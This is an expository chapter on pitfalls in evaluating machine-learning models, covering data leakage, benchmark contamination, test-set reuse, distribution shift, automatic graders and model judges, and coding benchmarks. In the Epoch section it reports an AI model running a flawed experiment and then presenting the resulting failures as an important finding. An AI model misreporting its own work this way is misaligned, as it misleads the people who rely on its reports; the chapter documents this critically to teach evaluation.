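Leakage is harder to prevent when there is no record of which cases are related. A recent example comes from drug design, where developers train models to predict how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein. Many train on the PDBbind database and test on the CASF benchmark. The CASF complexes, each a protein with a molecule bound to it, also appear in PDBbind, so developers have to remove them before training.

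*Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* (Graber, Stockinger and colleagues, 2025) compared every test complex with every training complex on the protein's shape, the molecule's chemical structure and the molecule's position in the protein. It found that 49% of the test complexes had a close match in the training data, usually with a similar binding strength.

They then removed the close matches, along with many near-duplicates within the training data, and retrained two leading models. Pafnucy's error rose from 1.046 to 1.484. The scale is logarithmic, with 1 meaning a tenfold error in binding strength, so Pafnucy's typical error grew from about 11-fold to about 30-fold. The other model, GenScore, worsened much less.

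Two further tests support leakage as the explanation. A program that averaged the binding strengths of the five most similar training complexes had an error of 1.517, which was competitive with some published models. Graber and colleagues also removed the protein from the input to their own model, GEMS. Trained on the original data, this version had an error of 1.424, lower than that of several published models that used the protein. It had no information about how the molecule fits the protein, so it must have relied on what it had memorized about similar molecules.

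Removing training data might itself have made the models worse, so Graber and colleagues checked the 144 test complexes that had no close match even in the original data. GEMS had a lower error on these when trained on the smaller, cleaned dataset (1.367) than when trained on the original (1.483). At least for GEMS, the near-duplicates had improved the benchmark score while making predictions for unfamiliar complexes worse.

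A new complex may closely resemble an old one, so testing only on newer data does not ensure that the test cases are unfamiliar to the model. *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?* tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models on 2,600 structures released after the models' training data ended. Accuracy fell substantially on structures that were less similar to the training data, according to a review on PREreview.

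Developers can instead split the data by similarity, but they have to decide which kind of similarity matters. The *Addendum* to a paper on DataSAIL, a data-splitting tool, describes an alternative split of PDBbind in which proteins in the training part share at most 50% of their sequence with proteins in the other parts. But drug molecules in the training part can have a similarity of up to 0.99 to those in the other parts, on a scale where 1 is identical, so a model could still benefit from memorizing molecules.

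### Test questions in language models' training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, so the training data can include benchmark questions that people have posted online. Researchers call this form of leakage *contamination*. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several ways it can happen. The training data may contain the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that work through its questions. Developers may also train a model on similar questions and answers, or deliberately include test items to raise its score.

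Suppose a model would answer 60% of a benchmark's questions correctly without memorisation, but it has memorised the answers to one-fifth of them. It scores 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%, and would rank above an uncontaminated model that scores 65%.

The clearest evidence that contamination raises scores comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately add test items to the training data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers added test sentences and their translations to the training data of two models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Their scores substantially overstated how well the models could translate, especially for the larger model and for languages with little training text. The experiment did not measure how much contamination there is in any commercial model.

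One warning sign is that a model can complete a benchmark question word for word. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that a small model, Qwen-1.8B, could reproduce every tested five-word sequence in 223 questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. This shows memorisation, but the questions may not have come from the test set, because GSM8K also has a public training set.

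Another sign is a sudden drop in performance on questions written after a model's training data ended. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 did far worse on new medium-to-hard programming problems than on older ones. New problems may also be harder, so the comparison is more convincing if people find both sets equally difficult.

Developers can search the training data for test questions and delete them, but a text search may miss paraphrases and translations. *Beyond the Black Box* cites experiments in which training on altered copies of test items raised scores almost as much as training on clean, relevant data. Keeping a benchmark private helps, though *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even restricted benchmarks may reach new models indirectly, for example when developers train one model on another's outputs.

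Benchmark writers can also design questions to reveal contamination. They give each question two equally acceptable answers and randomly choose one to count as correct. A model without access to the answer key will score about 50% on average, however capable it is. A score of 80% on 1,000 such questions would be strong evidence that the model had learned the key.

### Using up a test set

Even if no test answer reaches the training data, developers can learn about the test set from its scores. If they keep every change that raises the score, some of those changes will have helped only by luck.

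Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this with random numbers in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random inputs and a label chosen by a simulated coin flip, so no predictor could be right more than 50% of the time on new cases.

In a simulation, an analyst looked for inputs that seemed related to the label in the training data, then checked them against the held-out data. The analyst kept an input only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in both. The model then took a majority vote among 500 of these inputs. Its accuracy was over 63% on both sets, so comparing the two, which is the usual check for overfitting, did not reveal a problem, but the model was right only half the time on fresh data.

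We can work out where the 63% comes from. A random correlation is more than one standard deviation above zero about 15.9% of the time, and equally often more than one below. The chance that an input passes in both sets with the same sign is therefore 2 × 0.159², or about 5%, which gives roughly 500 of the 10,000 inputs. Those that pass are on average about 1.5 standard deviations from zero in the held-out data. Each is almost useless alone, but with $k$ of them and $n$ held-out cases, the accuracy of the vote on the held-out data is about

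$$\Phi\left(1.5\sqrt{k/n}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With $k = 500$ and $n = 10{,}000$, this is about 63%.

The same square root appears in the theory of test-set reuse. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, contrast two scales of error for $k$ models and $n$ test cases. If developers fix all the models in advance, the largest error in any model's score is on the order of

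$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{n}}$$

If they use earlier scores to design later models, a simple strategy can produce an error as large as

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

With 10,000 cases and 1,000 models, the first expression is about 0.03 and the second about 0.32. Both are order-of-magnitude estimates, unlike the exact margins calculated earlier from Hoeffding's inequality. An error of 3 percentage points might change a ranking, but one of 32 points could make a useless model look good.

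### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues also designed a way to keep using a test set safely. Analysts can do whatever they like with the training data, but a program called Thresholdout controls access to the held-out data. For each model an analyst submits, the program follows these steps:

1. It calculates the model's average score on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. It checks whether the two differ by more than a threshold, such as 0.04, with a little random noise added.
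3. If they don't, it returns the training score, which the analyst already knew.
4. If they do, it returns the held-out score with more noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Suppose a model is right on 70% of the training cases and 69% of the held-out cases. Thresholdout returns the training score, 70%, so the analyst learns only that the two scores are close. If the held-out accuracy is instead 60%, the analyst gets a figure near 60% and uses up part of the budget. As long as few queries reveal overfitting, most answers reveal little about the held-out data, so the number of safe queries can grow exponentially with the number of held-out cases.

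In the random-label experiment, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting to the held-out data, and the accuracy it reported was within about 0.04 of the true accuracy. When the researchers made 20 of the inputs slightly informative, the analyst could still find a good model. The proof does not guarantee these results, because the experiments used looser settings than it requires. A threshold of 0.04 also makes the method unsuitable for comparing models whose accuracies differ by 1 percentage point.

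A simpler remedy is to keep a second test set that nobody uses until the end, as Arc Institute did for the Virtual Cell Challenge. Organisers can also limit the number of submissions. Public leaderboards for language models need such limits too. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* cites evidence that OpenAI, Google and Meta could test several variants of a model on chatbot leaderboards, which distorted the rankings.

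### Why old benchmarks have lasted

By 2019, researchers had been comparing models on ImageNet for almost a decade, so the worst-case theory gave reason to expect badly inflated scores. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this by building a new test set of 10,000 pictures. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to select them using the original instructions.

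Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, the drop mentioned earlier. With $\hat{R}$ again for the empirical error and $R$ for the expected error, the difference between the old and new test errors has three parts:

$$\hat{R}_{\text{old}} - \hat{R}_{\text{new}} = (\hat{R}_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}}) + (R_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{new}}) + (R_{\text{new}} - \hat{R}_{\text{new}})$$

The first part includes any effect of reusing the old test set. The second comes from differences between the two populations of pictures, and the third from chance in drawing the new sample. With 10,000 pictures, chance accounts for only about 1 point.

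Newer models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones, which is evidence against reuse as the cause of the fall. If reuse were the cause, newer models should have lost the most, because their developers had learned from more earlier scores. AlexNet, from 2012, fell from 56.5% on the old test to 44.0% on the new one, while the best model on the old test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. That model's lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 to 28.2 points, and the ranking of models barely changed.

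Recht and colleagues conclude that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate pictures, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly. Harder pictures can also widen the gaps between models, so the result does not rule out a small effect from reusing the test set, but it is strong evidence against anything like the worst case.

Mania and colleagues offer one reason why. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of pictures on average, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. Testing a second model that errs on nearly the same pictures as the first adds little chance of a lucky score. In the extreme case, testing 1,000 identical models carries no more risk of a lucky score than testing one.

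By one estimate, similarity between models allows about four times as many to be tested on ImageNet with the same margin of error, assuming developers fixed the models in advance. Similarity also remained high among models from large automated searches on CIFAR-10, another picture benchmark. It would not offer the same protection if a search deliberately combined differences that improved the score by chance, as the analyst did in the random-label experiment.

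### Distribution shift

The ImageNet result shows that a score can fall by more than 10 points even when researchers try to reproduce the original conditions. In ordinary use, nobody keeps the conditions constant. A difference between the cases a model is tested on and the cases it is used on is called *distribution shift*.

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes several ways the data a medical model receives can change. A hospital may change its record-keeping software, so that the same facts reach the model in a different format. Wealthier people may move into the area and bring different patterns of disease. A celebrity's diagnosis may prompt many more people to ask for a test, which changes who gets tested.

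Sometimes only the mix of cases changes. Suppose a model has the error rates from an earlier example, 2% on nine-tenths of cases and 32% on the difficult tenth, or 5% overall. At a specialist hospital where four in ten cases are difficult, the expected error is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 32% = 14%, even though the model is as accurate as before on each kind of case. The hospital can calculate this from the original test results if it knows what share of its cases are difficult. But if its scanner produces different images, the 2% and 32% may no longer hold, and the hospital needs new labelled cases to find out.

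### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prompt antibiotics can save lives. Epic, an American company whose software many hospitals use for patient records, used data from three health systems to develop a model that warns of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, although there was little independent evidence of how well it worked.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

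Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays. At the hospital's chosen alert level, the model flagged 6,971 stays, but only 843 of them involved sepsis. It therefore missed two-thirds of the cases, and about seven of every eight flagged stays were false alarms. An alert could have helped most when doctors had not given antibiotics promptly, which was true of only 183 of the 843 stays.

Distribution shift is probably only part of the explanation. Epic defined sepsis differently from Wong and colleagues, so the two AUCs do not measure quite the same thing. The news site STAT also reported that one of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. That input can improve a test score because it shows that the doctor already suspects an infection, but an alert is then of little use.

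In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Fahad Kamran and colleagues tested a sepsis prediction model on later data from the same hospital. The model did well when they counted its predictions from the whole stay, with an AUC of 0.87. The AUC fell to 0.62 for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and was close to 0.5, or chance, for those made before doctors had ordered a blood test for infection.

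The pandemic had already caused a clearer case of distribution shift. In April 2020, the Michigan hospital switched the model off because the change in its patients was causing spurious alerts. The sudden rise in alerts was a useful warning because it appeared before anyone knew which patients had sepsis.

In 2022, STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. Epic adopted a more standard definition of sepsis, made the model rely less on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Local training can reduce the mismatch between the training data and a hospital's patients, but each hospital then has a different model, so one hospital's test results no longer apply directly to another hospital's model.

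Hospitals can also update a model as conditions change. Hatherley warns that even a small update may change a model's behaviour substantially, and that adding training data sometimes lowers accuracy. Two patients with identical records could get different diagnoses if one is diagnosed before an update and the other after, and the later diagnosis would not necessarily be right. Doctors who have learned when to trust the old version may also make more mistakes until they get used to the new one. Hospitals should therefore test each updated version on recent local cases before relying on it.

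### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two models can have the same test score and still respond differently to a shift. Suppose a hospital measures each patient's temperature with two thermometers that always agree. Write $x_1$ and $x_2$ for their readings, and let a model estimate the true temperature as

$$f_w(x) = w x_1 + (1-w) x_2$$

Every value of $w$ gives the same predictions at this hospital, so no test there can distinguish between them. At another hospital, the first thermometer is accurate but the second reads $d$ degrees too high, so the squared error is $(1-w)^2 d^2$. If $d$ is 2, the squared error is 0 for a model that uses only the first thermometer, 1 for one that averages the two, and 4 for one that uses only the second.

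In *underspecification*, the training data and the test score do not determine which of several different models a developer gets. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues studied it in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, first released in 2020. They trained groups of models on the same data, by the same method, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as a model's starting values. The models in each group scored almost the same on the ordinary test.

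The researchers then gave the models *stress tests*, which change the test cases in a specific way. Models that had been equally good at recognising ordinary photographs differed much more in accuracy on pixelated ones. Models that detected eye disease equally well differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The choice of random seed, which developers usually treat as unimportant, had affected how well the models would work in some clinics.

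An ordinary test set cannot reveal these differences, however large it is, because it contains only the kinds of cases on which the models agree. Developers can look for them by training several versions with different seeds and comparing their predictions under changed conditions the developers expect in use, such as a new camera. If the versions disagree, at least one must be wrong, but even versions that agree may share a mistake. Developers who use a stress test to choose a version also need fresh cases to estimate how well that version handles the change.

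## Correcting an automatic grader with a few expert checks

A hospital that tests each new version of a model on local cases needs labels for those cases, which are expensive if an expert has to spend an hour on each. Developers can save some of that time with an *automatic grader*, a program, test suite or model that scores outputs without a person. It can score every output, but some of its grades will be wrong. Experts are more reliable but can check only a few outputs. Developers can combine the two in four steps:

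1. Run the automatic grader on every output and note the share it passes.
2. Pick a random sample of outputs and have experts grade them without seeing the automatic grades.
3. Calculate how far the grader's pass rate in the sample is above or below the experts' pass rate.
4. Correct the overall automatic pass rate by that difference.

Suppose a grader passes 70% of 10,000 outputs, and experts check a random sample of 200. The grader passed 140 of these, but the experts pass only 100. They reject 45 that the grader passed (false passes) and accept 5 that it failed (false fails). The grader's pass rate in the sample is 20 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for all the outputs is 70% − 20% = 50%.

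### Prediction-powered inference

Survey statisticians have long used this correction, which they call the difference estimator. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended it to many other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients, and showed how to calculate valid margins of error for them. Write $g_i$ for the automatic grade of output $i$ and $y_i$ for the expert's grade, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the grader scores $N$ outputs and experts check $n$, the estimated pass rate is

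$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (g_j - y_j)$$

The first term is the automatic pass rate, and the second is the correction. The *standard error*, which is the typical size of the estimate's chance error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{g-y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_g}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{g-y}$ is the variance of the disagreement between grader and experts, and $\sigma^2_g$ is the variance of the automatic grades. (The formula treats the two sets of outputs as separate, but the difference is negligible when experts check only 200 of 10,000.)

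In the example, the disagreement is 1 for 45 outputs, −1 for 5 and 0 for the other 150. Its average is 0.2 and its variance is 50/200 − 0.2² = 0.21. The variance of the automatic grades is also 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The standard error is √(0.21/200 + 0.21/10,000), or 3.3 percentage points. If the hospital had used only the experts' 200 grades, the estimate would also have been 50%, with a standard error of 3.5 points, so the grader barely improved the precision.

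A better grader makes a large difference. Suppose the grader again passes 70% of all outputs and 140 of the sample, but makes only 6 false passes and 2 false fails.

| | Poor grader | Good grader |
|---|---|---|
| False passes in the sample of 200 | 45 | 6 |
| False fails in the sample | 5 | 2 |
| Agreement with the experts | 75% | 96% |
| Corrected estimate of the pass rate | 50% | 68% |
| Standard error with the grader | 3.3 points | 1.5 points |
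| Standard error from the experts alone | 3.5 points | 3.3 points |
| Expert checks needed for the same precision without the grader | 233 | about 990 |

The poor grader saves 33 expert checks, while the good one saves almost 800. Running either grader on more outputs would barely help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 expert checks.

Skipping the correction would be much worse. If the hospital treated the poor grader's 10,000 grades as correct, it would report a pass rate of 70% with a 95% margin of only 0.9 points, although the true rate is probably near 50%. More automatic grades would narrow the margin without correcting the error.

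The method makes no assumptions about how the grader works or why it errs. But the experts' sample must be random and come from the same population as the other outputs, and the grader must not have been adjusted to fit that sample. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, calculate what the checked labels establish when the sample isn't random. If experts pass 100 of 200 outputs picked for convenience from a collection of 10,000, the other 9,800 could all be right or all be wrong, so the pass rate for the whole collection could be anything from 1% to 99%.

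### How much weight to give the grader

A sufficiently bad grader makes the basic estimate worse than using experts alone. With 60 false passes and 20 false fails in the sample, the estimate is still 50%, but its standard error is 4.3 points instead of 3.5. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version that avoids this by multiplying every automatic grade by a weight $\lambda$:

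$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (y_j - \lambda g_j)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is the basic estimate, and with $\lambda = 0$ it ignores the grader. Any weight fixed in advance gives the right answer on average, so the developer can choose the one with the smallest standard error. If there are so many automatic grades that their own sampling error is negligible, the best weight reduces the variance to a fraction $1 - \rho^2$ of what the experts alone would give, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the automatic and expert grades. A given number of expert checks then does the work of

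$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times as many. For the poor grader in the table, the best weight is about 0.6. It lowers the standard error from 3.3 to 3.0 points, so the 200 expert checks do the work of about 280.

In practice, developers have to estimate the best weight from the same few expert grades. Choi and colleagues cite research showing that this can add substantial uncertainty when there are few grades, so the guarantee of doing no worse than the expert grades alone holds only approximately for small samples.

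### Language models as judges

For essays, summaries and other free-form text, the automatic grader is often another language model, called a *model judge*. Model judges cost little to run, but *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists several systematic errors. A judge's verdict can change with the wording of its instructions or the order of the two answers it compares, and it can be wrong because of gaps in the judge's knowledge. In most evaluations, people still treat the verdicts as correct or use informal fixes, such as combining results from several differently worded instructions. Rewording the instructions may not remove a bias such as always favouring the first answer.

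Another way to correct a judge is to measure its two error rates separately. Let $s$ be the share of correct answers it accepts, $\alpha$ the share of incorrect answers it accepts, and $q$ the share of all answers it accepts. The true share of correct answers is then

$$\theta = \frac{q - \alpha}{s - \alpha}$$

In the first example, the poor grader accepted 95 of the 100 good outputs and 45 of the 100 bad ones, so the formula gives (0.70 − 0.45) / (0.95 − 0.45) = 0.50, the same as before. The gap $s - \alpha$ is in the denominator, so a small gap magnifies any error in the other figures. Overall agreement with experts is a poor measure of this gap. If a model is right 90% of the time, a grader that accepts everything agrees with the experts on 90% of outputs, but its gap is zero, so its verdicts are useless.

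Choi and colleagues tested how often this approach saves human work. They had eight language models answer up to 8,000 multiple-choice questions and then judge one another's answers, which gave 56 pairs of a model and a judge. For only 6 pairs, calibrating the judge required fewer human labels than having people grade a random sample of answers. On a second benchmark, whose questions include images, no pair needed fewer labels. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many human labels as grading the answers directly. The largest saving was about 31% fewer labels, when GPT-5.5 judged a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B.

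These results are partly due to the correction method, which uses human labels only to measure the judge's error rates and ignores what they show directly about the model. For the poor grader in the table, this method would need about twice as many labels as using the experts alone, whereas the weighted version of prediction-powered inference would need fewer. But Choi and colleagues' calculation favored the judges in one respect, because it left out the work of finding enough correct and incorrect answers to calibrate them.

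### Why a judge cannot save much work on the best models

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no method of correcting its verdicts can more than halve the number of expert labels needed.

Yes-or-no questions show where the limit comes from. Suppose a model and a judge each answer 900 of 1,000 such questions correctly, and the judge accepts the model's answer whenever the two answers match. The judge's verdict is then wrong exactly when its own answer is wrong. If both get the same 100 questions wrong, the judge accepts every answer and saves no work. The judge is most useful if the two never err on the same question, but even then it rejects 100 correct answers along with all 100 of the model's wrong ones.

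Even in this best case, the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth is only 0.44, so 100 expert labels do the work of 1 / (1 − 0.44) × 100, or 180. More generally, if the model and the judge both have accuracy $\theta$ of at least one half, the best case gives

$$\rho^2 = 1 - \frac{1}{2\theta}, \qquad \frac{1}{1-\rho^2} = 2\theta$$

Since $\theta$ cannot exceed 1, the judge can at most double the value of each label. Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings in their experiments.

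The limit matters most for the newest models, because there may be no better model to judge them. It does not apply when a strong model judges a weak one, or when the grader has information the model lacked, such as an answer key. The good grader in the table was right 96% of the time when judging a model that was itself right 68% of the time, and it increased the value of each label almost fivefold.

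Developers can sometimes get more from unlabelled data by evaluating several models together. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to do this for classifiers, which sort cases into categories. The method assumes that the classifiers give cases in each category a typical pattern of scores. For example, if three classifiers give most toxic comments scores near 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, an unlabelled comment with similar scores is probably toxic. The method estimates these patterns from the labelled and unlabelled data, uses them to estimate how likely each unlabelled case is to belong to each category, and evaluates the classifiers against those probabilities.

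With 20 to 100 labelled cases and 1,000 unlabelled ones, the method's estimates of measures such as accuracy and AUC had on average about one-fifth of the error of estimates from the labelled cases alone. Doubling the number of labels would reduce a typical sampling error by only 29%. But the method has a weaker guarantee than prediction-powered inference, because it relies on the estimated patterns being right for cases that nobody checks. If the classifiers share a mistake, their agreement may look like evidence that they are correct.

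### Which outputs experts should check

Many models give a confidence score with each answer. Sending experts only the low-scoring answers is a sensible way to find mistakes to fix, but it gives a misleading error rate unless the calculation allows for how the sample was chosen.

Suppose a model is confident about 9,000 of its outputs and unsure about the other 1,000. If 10% of the confident outputs and 60% of the unsure ones are wrong, its overall error rate is 15%. Experts who check 100 outputs from each group should find about 10 mistakes in the first and 60 in the second, an error rate of 35% among the 200 checked. To estimate the overall rate, analysts weight each group's error rate by its share of all outputs: 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15%.

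The split of checks between the groups also affects precision. With 100 checks in each group, the standard error is 2.7 points. Splitting the checks in proportion to group size, with 180 in the large group and 20 in the small one, reduces it to 2.3 points. A simple random sample of 200 gives 2.5 points, so an equal split is less precise than ignoring the model's confidence.

Choi and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated audits of GPT-5.5, which answered 80.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. They grouped its answers by reported confidence and repeatedly drew 200 for checking. The typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 points when each group got the same number of checks, and 2.46 points when the checks were proportional to group size. The best possible split reduced the error only to 2.41 points, and an auditor would have to know in advance how variable each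 group was to calculate it. A simple random sample would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points, so grouping by confidence helped a little when the checks were proportional.

This works even if the confidence values are not well calibrated, as long as more confident answers are right more often than less confident ones. However, the experiment used the benchmark's answer key in place of experts. In real audits, experts disagree with one another, especially about outputs that have no single correct answer.

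### Software patches that pass their tests

Software is a good field for comparing an automatic grader with experts. In *SWE-bench Verified*, a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects, a language model writes a *patch*, a proposed change to a program's code. Tests then automatically check whether the patch solves the problem. Normally, the project's *maintainers* decide whether to accept a patch, and they care about more than whether it passes the tests.

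In a study published in March 2026, researchers recruited four active maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 AI-written patches. The patches came from five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their reasons. As a control, they reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. The researchers did not tell them who wrote the patches.

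The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had once accepted all of them. The researchers therefore divided the maintainers' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would get an adjusted rate of 50%. The automatic scores were about 35 percentage points higher than the raw rates and about 24 points higher than the adjusted rates (standard error 2.7 points). The researchers estimated that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

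Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or did not fix the problem, so taste cannot explain the whole gap. The result was similar when the researchers counted every patch that a maintainer considered at least 80% of the way to being acceptable.

Almost all of the tests' mistakes were false passes. The researchers assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that had failed the tests, and checked this with 31 such patches for 27 problems. The maintainers found a valid patch among them for only one problem.

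The standard error understates the uncertainty in the gap because it leaves out sampling error in the human control. The 68% acceptance rate for human patches is based on 47 patches, so it has a standard error of about 7 points. If the true rate were 61% or 75%, the gap would be roughly 20 or 27 points, respectively. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI patch as a good human one.

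The study has other limits:

- It covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems.
- The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches.
- The models had one attempt and no chance to revise their work, whereas human developers usually respond to reviewers' comments. The researchers therefore do not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches.
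- All the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the gap for current models may be different.

The researchers also found that the maintainers' rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic scores. This would mean the tests were becoming more misleading, as Goodhart's law would predict if developers optimised for them. But the standard error was 5.5 points, and the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the analysis included only models that were the best when they were released.

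Developers need a fresh sample of expert reviews for each model they want to evaluate, rather than subtracting 24 points from every new model's score, because the types of mistake differed between models. GPT-5, for example, did substantially worse on code quality than Anthropic's models.

### Broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

Automatic graders can also reject good work. OpenAI stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified because of design flaws and contamination, and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, by OpenAI, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

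An automatic filter first examined each task's instructions, its tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these tasks by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgment. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%).

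There are four main kinds of fault. Some tests require details that are not in the instructions, such as a particular way of writing the solution, so they reject working patches. Some instructions omit a requirement that the tests enforce, and others point towards the wrong behaviour. These three kinds mostly produce false fails. The fourth kind, tests that check too little, produces false passes. The engineers chose it as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%.

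If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have gained at least 10 points by passing broken tasks. It may have passed some because their tests check too little, and others because it guessed an unstated requirement or had seen the original solution in its training data, but the score alone cannot distinguish these cases.

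The 30% estimate may be too low, because the reviewers examined only the tasks that the filter had flagged, and the filter may have missed broken tasks among the other 445. OpenAI could estimate how many it missed by having engineers review a random sample of those 445. If all 60 tasks in a sample were sound, for example, probably fewer than 5% of the 445 would be broken, which would add at most about 3 percentage points to the estimate.

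OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. The tests in both SWE-bench benchmarks came from real projects, whose developers wrote them to check one particular solution rather than every possible one. Other benchmarks also have problems. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed eight benchmarks. It verified one, found three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

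### Grading real work by hand

Epoch AI has also evaluated models without an automatic grader. It gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing a graphic, planning a research project and drafting a short article. Its staff graded the results against a *rubric*, a list of requirements they would expect an employee's work to meet.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. They warn that 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met mainly the easier requirements. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these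 failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. A grader that only checked whether the report contained a clear finding would have passed it.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard for employees. The six included the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, so a top score on the index did not guarantee that Epoch could use a model's work without revising it.

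These results apply to one organisation's work and standards, and an average over 11 tasks could change noticeably if Epoch replaced one or two of them. The way Epoch selects tasks also lowers the scores. It removed a simple chart-making task from the October set because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, a low average will mean that the remaining tasks are hard, but it won't measure what share of all Epoch's work the models could do.

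## Testing without knowing the right answers

Every method so far needs some correct answers, even if only 200 from experts. Sometimes nobody can supply any, because the outcome is decades away or the model is better at the task than any expert. People can still check whether the model's answers contradict one another, test it on simulated data for which they chose the correct answers, compare it with other models, or ask for an output that a computer can verify. Except for computer verification, these methods are better at showing that a model is bad than that it is good.

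### Consistency rules

Suppose a programmer who does not know the sine of 40° wants to test a function that calculates sines. The programmer does know that sin(x) always equals sin(180° − x), so the function should return the same number for 40° and 140°. If it returns 0.64 for one and 0.66 for the other, at least one of these is wrong. Software engineers use this method, which has been called *metamorphic testing* since 1998, to get around the test oracle problem.

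Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, apply the idea to machine-learning models. Let $P$ be a relation between inputs, and $Q$ a relation that must then hold between the true answers. A model $f$ is consistent with the rule if

$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \Rightarrow Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots)$$

For the sine function, $P$ means that two angles add up to 180°, and $Q$ means that the two outputs are equal.

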